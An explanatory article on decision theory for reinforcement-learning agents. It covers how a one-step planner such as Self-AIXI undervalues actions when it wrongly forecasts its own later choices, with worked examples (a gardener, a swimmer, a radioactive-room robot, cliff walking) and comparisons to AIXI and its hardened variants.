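# Mistaken distrust of one's future self: how a planning agent's wrong forecast of its own policy makes it undervalue actions

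## How a planner can treat its own later choices

Mistaken self-distrust occurs when an agent that plans by predicting its own behaviour wrongly forecasts that it will choose badly later, and so rejects an action that would have turned out well. The mathematical theory of idealised learning agents makes this problem precise, but philosophers and decision theorists have long disagreed about the related question of whether a person deciding what to do today should treat tomorrow's choice as hers to settle or as a fact to predict.

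### Policies, values and a packet of seed

The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, for every history. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. Because both rules may depend on the whole history, one wrong action can make a reward permanently unavailable.

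Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step the agent has to wait for it, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 that lies two steps off is worth 0.81 today. The value of a policy π at a history h is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(h)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots\right]$$

The action-value is the expected discounted reward of taking a particular action a now and following a stated policy afterwards:

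$$Q^{\pi}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma V^{\pi}(hae)\right]$$

Here e is the percept that follows the action, r is the reward in it, and hae is the history with both added on. The optimal value V* is the expected reward when every later choice is the best available. (Many papers multiply all of these by 1 − γ to keep them between 0 and 1, which leaves the ranking of actions as it was.)

A gardener has a packet of seed. She can sell it at once for a reward of 0.4, which ends the task, or sow it for no immediate reward. If she sows it, she waters or neglects the bed at the second step, then harvests the crop or leaves it to rot at the third. Once she has sown the seed, only harvesting brings a reward.

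```
sell ................................. 0.4
sow ---- neglect ..................... 0
     \-- water ---- leave ............ 0
                \-- harvest .......... 1
```

What is sowing worth to her at the first step? That depends on how she treats the two choices she has yet to make.

A sequential planner chooses its present action by assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Its action-value puts a maximum wherever a later choice comes up:

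$$Q^{*}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q^{*}(hae,a')\right]$$

Working back from the end of the tree, the gardener finds that harvesting is better than leaving, and therefore that watering is better than neglect. Sowing is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, so the gardener sows.

A one-step planner optimises only its present action. For everything after that it relies on a self-model, a probability distribution over its own future actions, written ζ. Where the sequential planner has a maximum, the one-step planner has an average:

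$$Q^{\zeta}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma \sum_{a'}\zeta(a'\mid hae)\,Q^{\zeta}(hae,a')\right]$$

Suppose that, according to the gardener's self-model, she will water with probability 0.6 and, if she has watered, harvest with probability 0.7. Sowing is then worth 0.81 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. Selling is worth 0.4, so she sells.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the one-step planner, despite its name, considers rewards beyond the next one. It looks as far ahead as the sequential planner, but it evaluates an action based on what it expects to do afterwards, while the sequential planner considers what would be best to do afterwards.

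Between the two lies the k-step planner, which optimises its next k actions, the present one included, and predicts the rest. Meulemans and colleagues define it by recursion:

$$Q_{k}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma \max_{a'}Q_{k-1}(hae,a')\right],\qquad Q_{1}=Q^{\zeta}$$

With k = 2, the gardener maximises over the watering choice too and relies on the forecast only for the harvest. Sowing is then worth 0.81 × 0.7 = 0.567, which is more than selling is worth. With k = 3, she maximises over the whole tree and is therefore a sequential planner.

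| Planner | Watering | Harvesting | Value of sowing | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | predicted (0.6) | predicted (0.7) | 0.34 | sell |
| Two-step | optimised | predicted (0.7) | 0.567 | sow |
| Sequential | optimised | optimised | 0.81 | sow |

The values increase down the table because an average never exceeds the maximum of the values averaged. With the environment model held fixed, replacing a prediction with an optimisation therefore never lowers an action-value. The two methods give the same value if the self-model is certain of the best action at every later history. Otherwise, the one-step planner gives a lower value to any action whose payoff depends on good behaviour later, and the reduction grows with the length of the chain of good behaviour required. Whether selling the seed is prudent or mistaken depends on what the gardener would really do after planting it,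 which the calculation doesn't determine.

### AIXI and Self-AIXI

The gardener knew how her garden worked. An agent that has to find this out needs beliefs about its environment as well as a way to plan, and the standard idealisation of such an agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a sequential planner. It starts with a very large class of candidate environments, roughly all those that a computer program could generate, and predicts percepts with a weighted mixture of them:

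$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Each candidate ν begins with a weight that shrinks exponentially with the length of its shortest description, so that simple worlds start out ahead. After every percept Bayes' rule adjusts the weights. A candidate gains if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses if it gave a lower one:

$$w(\nu\mid hae)=w(\nu\mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}$$

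AIXI takes the action with the highest optimal action-value in the mixture ξ. It calculates this value by assuming that it will also take the highest-value action at every later step. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a benchmark for what an agent with unlimited computing power could do.

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined a one-step counterpart, Self-AIXI, motivated by a pattern in practical systems. A pure planner must search afresh after each new observation, without reusing its earlier work. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero search some way ahead, then train a neural network to predict the resulting move, which gives the next search a better starting point. In effect, these programs learn to predict their own improved choices. Self-AIXI is the extreme case, with no search beyond the present action.

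It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds another over policies, which serves as its self-model:

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \omega(\pi\mid hae)=\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\zeta(a\mid h)}$$

Self-AIXI uses its percepts to update its beliefs about the environment, and its own actions to update its beliefs about which policy it is running. At each history, it picks the action with the highest action-value, assuming that ζ will choose all later actions.

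The gardener's self-model could have come from such a mixture, with equal weight on two hypotheses about herself. If she is diligent, she waters with probability 0.9 and then harvests with probability 0.8; if she is careless, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4. Both hypotheses make sowing equally likely, so sowing tells her nothing about which is true. The mixture gives watering a probability of 0.6. Seeing herself water would raise the weight on "diligent" from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and the probability of a harvest would then be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The 0.6 and 0.7 match the tree. The self-model is supposed to improve in the same way, because each good action the agent takes counts as evidence that it is the kind of agent that takes good actions.

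Catt and colleagues argue that, through this feedback, Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, under assumptions that need a closer look later. Self-AIXI is attractive in practice because it has to evaluate only one policy, its own predicted one. They note that the values of a policy the agent is actually following are typically easier to estimate than optimal values. They also tested rough, computable approximations of both agents in five small environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

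Meulemans and colleagues use a slightly different design, a single mixture over "universes" that each describe the agent and its surroundings together. One half of the resulting prediction is a self-model and the other half is an environment model. An action can change the agent's beliefs about both itself and its surroundings.

### Why an agent inside its world would predict itself

AIXI stands outside its environment and exchanges messages with it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares agents of this kind to Alexei, a man playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Every real agent is more like the paper's other character, Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. An embedded agent like Emmy has no clean input and output channels,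 is smaller than its environment, can reason about and change itself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it.

The world can alter the machinery that makes an agent's decisions. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that planned as AIXI does would keep going back into those rooms, each time intending to behave properly, because AIXI plans its decisions and so never learns to predict them. A one-step planner could learn what happens to it there.

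Limited computing power is another reason for a planner to predict its later choices instead of optimising them. With four actions and ten possible percepts, a plan ten steps deep covers 40¹⁰ histories, around ten thousand trillion, and a sequential planner has to find the best action at each one. A planner with a self-model can instead simulate what it would probably do and average the results. The idealised agents share only the structure of this shortcut, since Self-AIXI with a universal mixture is no more runnable than AIXI. Wyeth has come to doubt that we can learn anything directly about agents with bounded resources from the theory of AIXI, though he thinks we might from work on its approximations.

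An agent also needs a forecast of its own actions to predict rivals, partners or copies of itself, because they are predicting it too. Meulemans and colleagues give this as their main reason for including the agent in its own world model. They observe that several AI systems may well be instances of one underlying model, in which case an agent's forecast of itself is also a forecast of the others.

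These reasons don't require an agent to plan with its self-model. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded agent that keeps a full self-model and updates it on every action, but ignores it when choosing. Like AIXI, this agent assumes it will take the best action at each later step. Computing power and the radioactive room are reasons to use the self-model in planning, while the need to reason about other agents is, on its own, only a reason to have one. People seem to plan partly by predicting their own later choices and partly by assuming they will choose the best action. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) suggests that Self-AIXI arguably describes human planning, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

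### Fitting the agent into its own prior

A Bayesian learner can only come to believe what it did not rule out at the start. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave this requirement its usual name in 1993, when they studied players who learn about each other in a repeated game. They said that a prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what is actually true. For a self-predicting agent, the truth includes its own policy, so Self-AIXI's mixture over policies must give positive weight to the one it actually follows. If it does, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth along the histories its behaviour produces.

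The condition is hard to meet because an agent that does its best against a class of hypotheses tends to be more complicated than anything in the class. AIXI mixes over environments that programs can generate, but no program can generate AIXI's own behaviour, so a world containing a second AIXI lies outside the first one's beliefs. Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't help, because it changes the mixture and therefore which actions look best. The agent then follows a new policy, which may also be missing. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Their class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and defect ever after. The best reply to any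 mixture of these strategies is also in the class. If Tit-for-Tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best reply falls outside the class. Catt and colleagues needed Self-AIXI's policy to be in its own policy class and assumed that it was, without constructing a class for which this holds.

Reflective oracles remove this circularity. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers no program could compute. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, which may consult the same oracle, prints a 1 with probability greater than p. A program could ask which of two symbols it is more likely to print and then print the other, which would make any definite answer false. To avoid this contradiction, the oracle must answer correctly when the true probability is above or below p but may answer at random when the two are exactly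 equal. If it answers this program's question with a fair coin flip, the program prints each symbol half the time, which satisfies the rule. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class of policies computable with such an oracle contains a policy that can serve as a mixture over the whole class, and also a policy that makes Self-AIXI's choices with that mixture as its self-model. The agent's prior therefore includes its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues reach the same result and offer a second construction that doesn't need a reflective oracle. Reflective oracles are used in proofs and cannot be built, but for some of them an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answers, without ever showing how close the guesses are.

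## The failure in its simplest case

An agent whose prior contains its own policy may still give that policy very little weight. Wyeth illustrates what can happen then with an example he calls "sink or swim", which he credits to the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor. An agent stands on one island and wants to be on another. It would much rather stay where it is than drown, but it swims well enough to cross easily. Once in the water, it could also choose to sink.

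```
stay ................... s
jump ---- swim ......... g
     \--- sink ......... b          (b < s < g)
```

The best policy is to jump in and swim. A one-step planner on the shore can't assume it will swim after jumping, because it only has a forecast of what it will do in the water. If that forecast puts too much probability on sinking, the agent stays on its island.

### What the agent would do in the water

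Suppose somebody pushes the agent in. Swimming or sinking is now its present action, which a one-step planner optimises. Swimming brings g and sinking brings b. No choices come after that, so the self-model plays no part in the comparison. Since g is larger than b, the agent would swim even if its self-model had given swimming a probability of one in a thousand.

An agent can be badly wrong about its own future actions, even though they follow directly from its decision rule, because it forecasts them from a weighted mixture of policies without working out what the rule would select in the water. Two policies in the mixture can prescribe the same actions up to the jump and different ones afterward.

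The gardener with the packet of seed is in the same position. Applying the one-step rule to the later steps shows what she would do after sowing. At harvest time, she compares 1 with 0 and harvests. One step earlier, she values watering at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and neglect at 0, so she waters. If she always chooses by this rule and nothing interferes with her actions, sowing was worth 0.81 to her, more than the 0.4 she sold the seed for.

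### The definition

Mistaken self-distrust requires a correct environment model and an action whose payoff depends on a later choice. The error is that the self-model ζ gives the good choice a lower probability than the agent's real policy π does. In the example, the history h′ at which the agent has just jumped has

$$\zeta(\text{swim}\mid h')<\pi(\text{swim}\mid h')=1$$

and the action-value of jumping is therefore lower under ζ than under π. The standard of comparison is what the agent would really do, which may fall short of the best it could do. An agent that correctly expects to behave badly isn't making this mistake.

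An agent can undervalue an action and still choose it. If the agent values jumping at 0.6 when it is worth 1, it still jumps as long as staying is worth less than 0.6. The error changes the agent's choice only when some alternative is worth between 0.6 and 1.

### How much doubt keeps the agent ashore

Let p be the probability of swimming in the agent's forecast, and let s, g and b be values at the moment of decision, with any discounting already counted. The agent values jumping at pg + (1 − p)b. It jumps if this is more than s, which means

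$$p>\frac{s-b}{g-b}$$

With s = 0.5, g = 1 and b = 0, the threshold is 0.5. An agent with p = 0.4 values jumping at 0.4, so it stays and misses a crossing that would have brought it 1.

The threshold is the position of staying's value on a scale from the value of drowning to the value of arriving. Making drowning worse raises the threshold. With the other values unchanged, the agent needs p above 0.95 to leave home if b is −9, and above 0.995 if b is −99. When the misstep is worse, less doubt is enough to keep the agent at home, even though the agent would never make that misstep.

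The same inequality limits the damage. An agent that refuses to jump has s ≥ pg + (1 − p)b, which rearranges to

$$g-s\le(1-p)(g-b)$$

The left side is what the agent loses by staying. It can't exceed the agent's doubt multiplied by the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so an agent that is 99 per cent sure of itself loses at most one per cent of that gap. When the outcome depends on a single later choice, the loss can be large only if the agent has substantial doubt or the stakes are very high.

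An agent's mistaken distrust of itself can leave it worse off even if it still gets across. Suppose a ferry runs between the islands, and its fare reduces the value of arriving from 1 to 0.7. An agent with p = 0.6 would have jumped if there had been no ferry. Now it compares 0.7 with 0.6 and buys a ticket, giving up 0.3 to avoid a choice it would never have made. Mistaken self-distrust makes an agent favour any action that settles the outcome at once, such as buying a ferry ticket or selling a packet of seed.

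### Small doubts over a long crossing

The gardener's threshold was 0.4/0.81, or about 0.49. Each of her two forecasts was above it, but she needed to make both good choices. She sold because the product of the forecasts, 0.42, was below the threshold.

A longer crossing makes this worse. Suppose reaching the other island takes n good choices after the jump, one for each stretch of water, and a single bad one drowns the agent. If the self-model gives each good choice a probability of 0.9, the predicted chance of completing the crossing is 0.9ⁿ, which is also the agent's value for jumping under the values used above. The agent jumps when n is 6, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, and refuses when n is 7, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Once in the water, it would complete either crossing, because at every stretch swimming on has a positive value and sinking has none.

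Greater self-confidence raises the limit but does not remove it. At 0.99 per choice, the agent attempts a crossing of 68 stretches and refuses one of 69. The bound on the loss also weakens as the crossing gets longer, because at 0.9 per choice the doubt in it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which approaches 1. At that confidence, even if staying were worth only 0.05, the agent would choose it over a crossing of 29 stretches that would have brought it 1.

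This agent could look impatient to an observer. If a bad choice yields nothing, each further good choice needed to reach the final reward multiplies that reward's value by 0.9, in addition to the ordinary discount. An agent with γ = 0.95 then treats the reward as if its discount factor were 0.855. But impatience would reduce the value of every late reward, while self-distrust affects only rewards that depend on the agent's own conduct, so this agent would wait as long for a ferry as any other agent with γ = 0.95.

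The product 0.9ⁿ assumes that the agent's forecast for each stretch stays at 0.9 however many it has already swum. A mixture over policies usually behaves better than this, because it learns from each good choice. Suppose the agent, once in the water, gives half its weight to a policy that always swims on and half to one that swims on with probability 0.8 at each stretch. The forecast for the first stretch is again 0.9, but the forecast for the whole crossing is

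$$0.5+0.5\times0.8^{n}$$

For seven stretches the forecast is 0.60, and it never falls below 0.5 however long the crossing. In general, the forecast can't fall below the prior's weight on policies that are certain to swim all the way. The agent's real policy is one of these, so a prior with a grain of truth, meaning one that gives the real policy positive weight, keeps the forecast above zero. That weight may be tiny, however, and a lower bound of one in a million is too low to make the agent start swimming.

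Planning further ahead also helps. A k-step planner optimises the jump and the k − 1 choices after it, which leaves n − k + 1 choices to the forecast. With 0.9 per choice and no learning along the way, the values of jumping are:

| Good choices needed after the jump | One-step planner | Three-step planner |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53, jumps | 0.66, jumps |
| 7 | 0.48, stays | 0.59, jumps |
| 8 | 0.43, stays | 0.53, jumps |
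| 9 | 0.39, stays | 0.48, stays |

A two-step planner solves the original example, where only one choice follows the jump. On longer crossings, each extra step of planning lets the agent cross one more stretch of water, but it also multiplies the number of histories to search. Raising the forecast from 0.9 to 0.99 per choice adds 62 stretches without any extra search, provided the agent has some way to reach the better forecast.

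### Why the error lowers values

A wrong forecast could presumably err in either direction, so one might expect some self-models to make actions look better than they can possibly be. With a correct and fixed environment model, this can't happen. A self-model gives probabilities for the next action at every history, which makes it a policy in its own right, whether or not any agent follows it. Catt and colleagues define the optimal value as the highest value that any policy can achieve, so V^ζ ≤ V* at every history. Hence

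$$Q^{\zeta}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma V^{\zeta}(hae)\right]\le\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma V^{*}(hae)\right]=Q^{*}(h,a)$$

Planning for k steps and then following ζ is also a policy, so its value cannot exceed the optimal value. If the environment model is slightly wrong but its predicted percepts are close to the true ones, a policy's predicted value can exceed the optimal value only slightly. Wyeth therefore treats overestimates as the easier case when he examines how closely a one-step planner approaches the optimum.

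A one-step planner's self-model can't even overrate what the agent itself will achieve, as long as the agent carries out the actions it selects and keeps the same self-model and rewards. The reason is a standard result about policy iteration, a method that computes the values of a policy, switches to the actions that look best by those values, and repeats. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Iteration*, proves that the switch never lowers the value of any state. His proof covers problems with finitely many states, but the same steps work for histories. Let π be the policy of always taking the action with the highest value under ζ. An average can't exceed a maximum, so

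$$V^{\zeta}(h)\le\max_{a}Q^{\zeta}(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[r+\gamma V^{\zeta}(h\,\pi(h)\,e)\right]$$

The right side is the value of following π for one step and ζ from then on, and it is at least as high as the value of following ζ throughout. The same inequality applies to the V^ζ on the right, which extends π to two steps, then three, and so on. What remains for ζ shrinks with each extra factor of γ, so in the limit V^ζ ≤ V^π. (The forecast attached to an action has to count that action as evidence already, as it does when Wyeth and colleagues define Self-AIXI.) Together, the two results give

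$$Q^{\zeta}(h,a)\le Q^{\pi}(h,a)\le Q^{*}(h,a)$$

The second half of Van Roy's theorem says that the values of the two policies are equal everywhere only if the old policy was already optimal. Under these assumptions, any one-step planner that models its future behaviour as suboptimal will do better than it expects in at least one situation. For the swimmer, that situation is being in the water. Planning this way regularly makes an agent underrate itself, even if its prior isn't unusually pessimistic.

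The agent's estimate of an action's value can differ from the action's value given how the agent would really behave, and both can differ from its value under the best policy. Suppose a crossing takes ten good choices, the agent gives itself a 0.9 chance of making each one, and there is a raft beside the first stretch of water. Climbing onto the raft ends the task with a value of 0.45, slightly less than the value of staying ashore. The agent's self-model assigns zero probability to taking the raft, so the agent values jumping in at 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. Once in the water, it would compare 0.45 for the raft with 0.9⁹, or 0.39, for swimming on, and would take the raft. Jumping is therefore worth 0.45 given how the agent would behave, and 1 under the best policy. The agent is right to stay ashore, given how it would behave. But it would take the raft only because it distrusts itself over the remaining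 nine stretches, all of which it would in fact have swum.

Valuing an action above what the real policy earns is possible once one of the assumptions fails:

- The environment may corrupt the agent's actions. Suppose that cold water makes the agent sink half the time whatever it selects, while its self-model still gives swimming a probability of 0.9. It values jumping at 0.9 and earns 0.5 on average, so it jumps even if staying is worth 0.6.
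- Something may replace the self-model along the way. An agent facing six stretches at 0.9 values jumping at 0.53 and goes in. If new training then lowers its forecast to 0.8 per stretch, swimming on past the raft is worth 0.8⁵, or 0.33, and it settles for the raft's 0.45. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't have this effect, because the original self-model already includes a forecast for every history that might arise.
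- The agent's rewards may change, so that it later aims at something else.

In each of these cases, the value still can't exceed the highest value the agent could achieve under its present rewards if it controlled every action.

### Doubts about the water and changes of mind

An agent that trusts itself can still stay ashore. Suppose a sequential planner takes its own swimming for granted but gives a probability of 0.6 to a current that drowns every swimmer. It values jumping at 0.4, the same as the one-step planner that gave itself a 0.4 chance of swimming. Wyeth compares the one-step planner to AIXI and other Bayesian agents that believe their environment may contain inescapable traps. Such agents may also never try the action that would have turned out well. He finds the one-step planner's case more jarring because its designers could have made it trust itself simply by making it plan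 sequentially.

Planning ahead doesn't help with a supposed current, because the agent's choices can't change how the water moves. The two doubts also call for different evidence. Watching a log drift safely across would reassure an agent that feared the current, but not one that doubted it would choose to swim. The word "ability" can blur this distinction because it can refer both to whether the agent's arms are strong enough, which belongs in the environment model, and to whether the agent will use them, which belongs in the self-model.

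The distinction holds even for an agent that predicts its actions and percepts with a single distribution, since the prediction still divides into a self-model and an environment model. Wyeth proposes such an agent, called self-reflective AIXI. He argues that when the distributions are universal mixtures built with a reflective oracle, a single mixture and two separate mixtures give any history the same probability to within a constant factor. He concludes that choosing between the two designs is little more than choosing a starting bias.

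An agent can also be wary of its later choices because its preferences will change, but in that case its forecast may be accurate. The swimmer in the original example prefers arriving to drowning both on the shore and in the water, which is why it would swim once it was in. Suppose the crossing passes a sandbank, where the agent can stop for a reward of 0.5 or swim on for a reward of 0.8 one step later. With a constant discount factor of 0.9, it compares 0.5 with 0.72 when it gets there and swims on. It would have ranked the two options the same way from the shore, because the longer wait shrinks both rewards in the same proportion.

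Some ways of discounting don't have this property. Suppose the agent divides each reward by one plus the number of steps until it arrives. From the shore, three steps before the sandbank, stopping at the sandbank is worth 0.5/4 = 0.125 and swimming on is worth 0.8/5 = 0.16, so the agent wants to swim on. At the sandbank, stopping is worth 0.5 and swimming on is worth 0.8/2 = 0.4, so it stops. An agent on the shore would therefore be right to give itself little chance of getting past the sandbank.

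## When distrust of one's future self is warranted

A swimmer that assumed it would behave well would cross to the other island, but that assumption is sometimes false. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a dualist because it believes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real machine's memory can fail, its motors can wear out, and often a person can switch it off, so its later actions may differ from the ones it would choose.

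### The robot in the radioactive room

Bit flips do this to the clean-up robot, an example Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander. Suppose one room contains a leaking drum. Working on it from the doorway with a long tool is worth 0.6, while going in and sealing it is worth 1. But half the time, radiation inside the room makes the robot tip the drum over, which is worth 0.

A robot that plans like AIXI values going in at 1 because it expects to seal the drum. Going in earns it only 0.5 on average, less than it would earn from the doorway, yet it goes in again the next time.

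Experience doesn't help. After a hundred visits, the robot has recorded about fifty sealed drums, each followed by a reward of 1, and about fifty tipped drums, each followed by 0. Its environment model correctly predicted each reward from the action, so the accidents reveal no error in the model.

AIXI can still learn about some dangers that involve its own hardware. In an earlier example by Nate Soares, an agent can crack open a box of prizes only through a very long computation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets hot. Wyeth thinks that an approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn to avoid this, since the heat visibly affects the prizes. In the version he uses instead, the heat disrupts the agent's later decisions, and AIXI does not predict this disruption.

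### Two ways to allow for corrupted actions

Wyeth represents this kind of interference, called action corruption, as a function f. Given the history h and the action a that the agent has chosen, f gives the probability of each action a′ that the agent may carry out. An agent with policy π then behaves as if it had the policy

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'\mid h)=\sum_{a}f(a'\mid h,a)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

If the robot chooses to seal the drum while inside the room, f makes it seal the drum or tip it, each with probability 0.5. Outside the room, f does not change the robot's choices. Because f can depend on the whole history, it can also describe permanent damage, such as an arm that stops working after a fall.

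When there is corruption, a self-model should match f∘π, which describes what the agent will actually do. Distrust is warranted if f∘π gives the good action a low probability, and mistaken if only the self-model does.

Wyeth and Hutter's first remedy keeps sequential planning. Their "hardened AIXI", named after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation, doesn't rely on the record of actions it carried out. It uses its percepts to work out what it would have chosen at every earlier step, starting from the first:

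$$a^{*}_{t}=\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^{*}_{1}e_{1}\dots a^{*}_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

It then plans from this reconstructed history, in which the robot chose to seal the drum on all hundred visits and the drum tipped over on about fifty of them. The robot can now learn that, in its environment, choosing to seal a drum in that room works half the time. If a program can compute the corruption, AIXI's candidate environments already include one that behaves this way. The robot comes to value going in at 0.5 and works from the doorway. It still assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, but no longer that the choice will take effect.

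A one-step planner reaches the same decision through its self-model, which learns from the actions the planner carries out. Suppose the robot's self-model starts with a weight of 0.99 on the hypothesis that the robot tips one drum in a hundred in this room, and 0.01 on the hypothesis that it tips half of them. The robot then values going in at about 0.99. Each tipped drum multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis by 0.5/0.01, or 50. If the robot tips a drum on its first visit, the weight on the second hypothesis rises to 0.34 and the value of going in falls to 0.83, so the robot tries again. After a second accident, the weight is 0.96 and the value is 0.52, and the robot stays in the doorway.

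Wyeth considers two kinds of corruption that a one-step planner handles well once it has learned to predict itself. In "noisy" situations, each choice has a small, equal chance of turning into some other action, and the planner picks the best action given that its later choices may also be changed. In "out-of-control" situations, the choice doesn't affect what the agent does, so all choices are equally good.

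The two designs would behave differently in a room that reversed the robot's controls. Hardened AIXI would learn to choose left when it wanted to go right. The one-step planner would keep choosing right and moving left, because its rule compares actions as if it could carry out the one it selects. Wyeth finds this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the action an agent wants to take if it has control. But from outside the room, the planner would correctly forecast that it would go the wrong way inside, so it might refuse a job that hardened AIXI could do.

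Hardening depends on the agent recomputing its past choices exactly, but a real system could only approximate them. If it had gained computing power since making those choices, it might calculate better ones and treat its old mistakes as corruption.

Wyeth and Hutter analysed "joint AIXI", a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions with the same kind of mixture it uses for percepts. They found that its predictions can fail even in an environment that only copies each action back as a percept. For some action sequences that no program could generate, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the copying rule. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They also prove that a standard rescaling of the probabilities restores learning in environments without randomness. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI avoids the problem by using a reflective oracle.

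### A learned model that misses a lock

Practical learning systems can also trust themselves too much. The post *World-models containing self-models* describes one that learns from experience a model of its world, which predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. The system uses the model to search through sequences of actions and starts on the best one. One action brings a fairly large reward but forces the system to do nothing for the rest of the episode.

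The system can repeat this mistake indefinitely. Its model learns which state the tempting action leads to and what happens when the system does nothing. But because the model takes every action as an input, it cannot record that the tempting action leads the system to do nothing. The search therefore continues to treat every later action as available.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and useful work earns 1 per step. At the first step only, the system can instead take a reward of 3 that locks its controls. The search values this option at 3 + 9 = 12, because it counts nine later steps of work that the lock would prevent, and it values working throughout at 10. The system therefore chooses the lock and earns 3.

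The post proposes a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so implicitly predicts what the system will do. The system would use the original model for the action it is considering and the new one for every later step, which makes it a one-step planner. If the state shows that the controls are locked, the new model learns that nothing more will happen, and the lock's value drops to 3.

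The repair also lets the system underestimate how well it will act later. Suppose the second model learned from early training, when the system picked at random among five actions, only one of them useful. The model then predicts useful work at each later step with probability 0.2, so the system values starting work at 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and takes the lock again. This time it predicts the lock's effect correctly, but it wrongly predicts that it would waste most later steps if it stayed free to choose. If it had started work, it would have chosen work over idleness at every step and earned 10.

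A reply to the post raises a problem for more ambitious self-models, which would reason about the agent's own program. An agent whose hypotheses are all the programs up to l bits long, and which runs each for up to t steps, needs about 2ˡt steps in total. With l = 20, that is about a million times the t steps each hypothesis gets. No hypothesis could predict such an agent by running it in full, so a bounded agent has to approximate itself, and the approximation can err in either direction.

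### The walk beside the cliff

The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has a standard example of warranted distrust. An agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, rewards are undiscounted. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, while stepping onto the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

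The agent also explores. With probability 0.1 it moves in a random direction, and otherwise it makes the move with the highest action-value. It learns these values by adjusting its estimate for each move towards a target. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, differ only in the target they use:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{SARSA: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')$$

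Here s′ is the state the agent reaches. In SARSA's target, a′ is the next move the agent actually selects, whether or not it is exploring. Q-learning uses the best next move, even if the agent makes a different one. Like a sequential planner, Q-learning values a square as if the agent would behave perfectly from there on, while SARSA's values account for the agent's mistakes.

The shortest safe route takes 13 moves and runs along the cliff edge. At each of the ten squares beside the cliff, the agent has a one in forty chance of randomly moving over the edge, which gives a 22 per cent chance of falling along the route. For an agent that keeps exploring, the 17-move route along the top row therefore adds four moves but avoids an expected loss of more than 22. Q-learning finds the edge route and keeps falling off it, while SARSA learns to stay away from the edge. *Comparison of Q-learning and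 SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* reports the same pattern in simulations, with SARSA taking less risk but more steps.

SARSA's caution is warranted only while the agent explores. If its designer switches exploration off and freezes the learned values, the agent will make four unnecessary moves on every walk to guard against slips it no longer makes. Q-learning's values, which were too high for the exploring agent, will then be correct.

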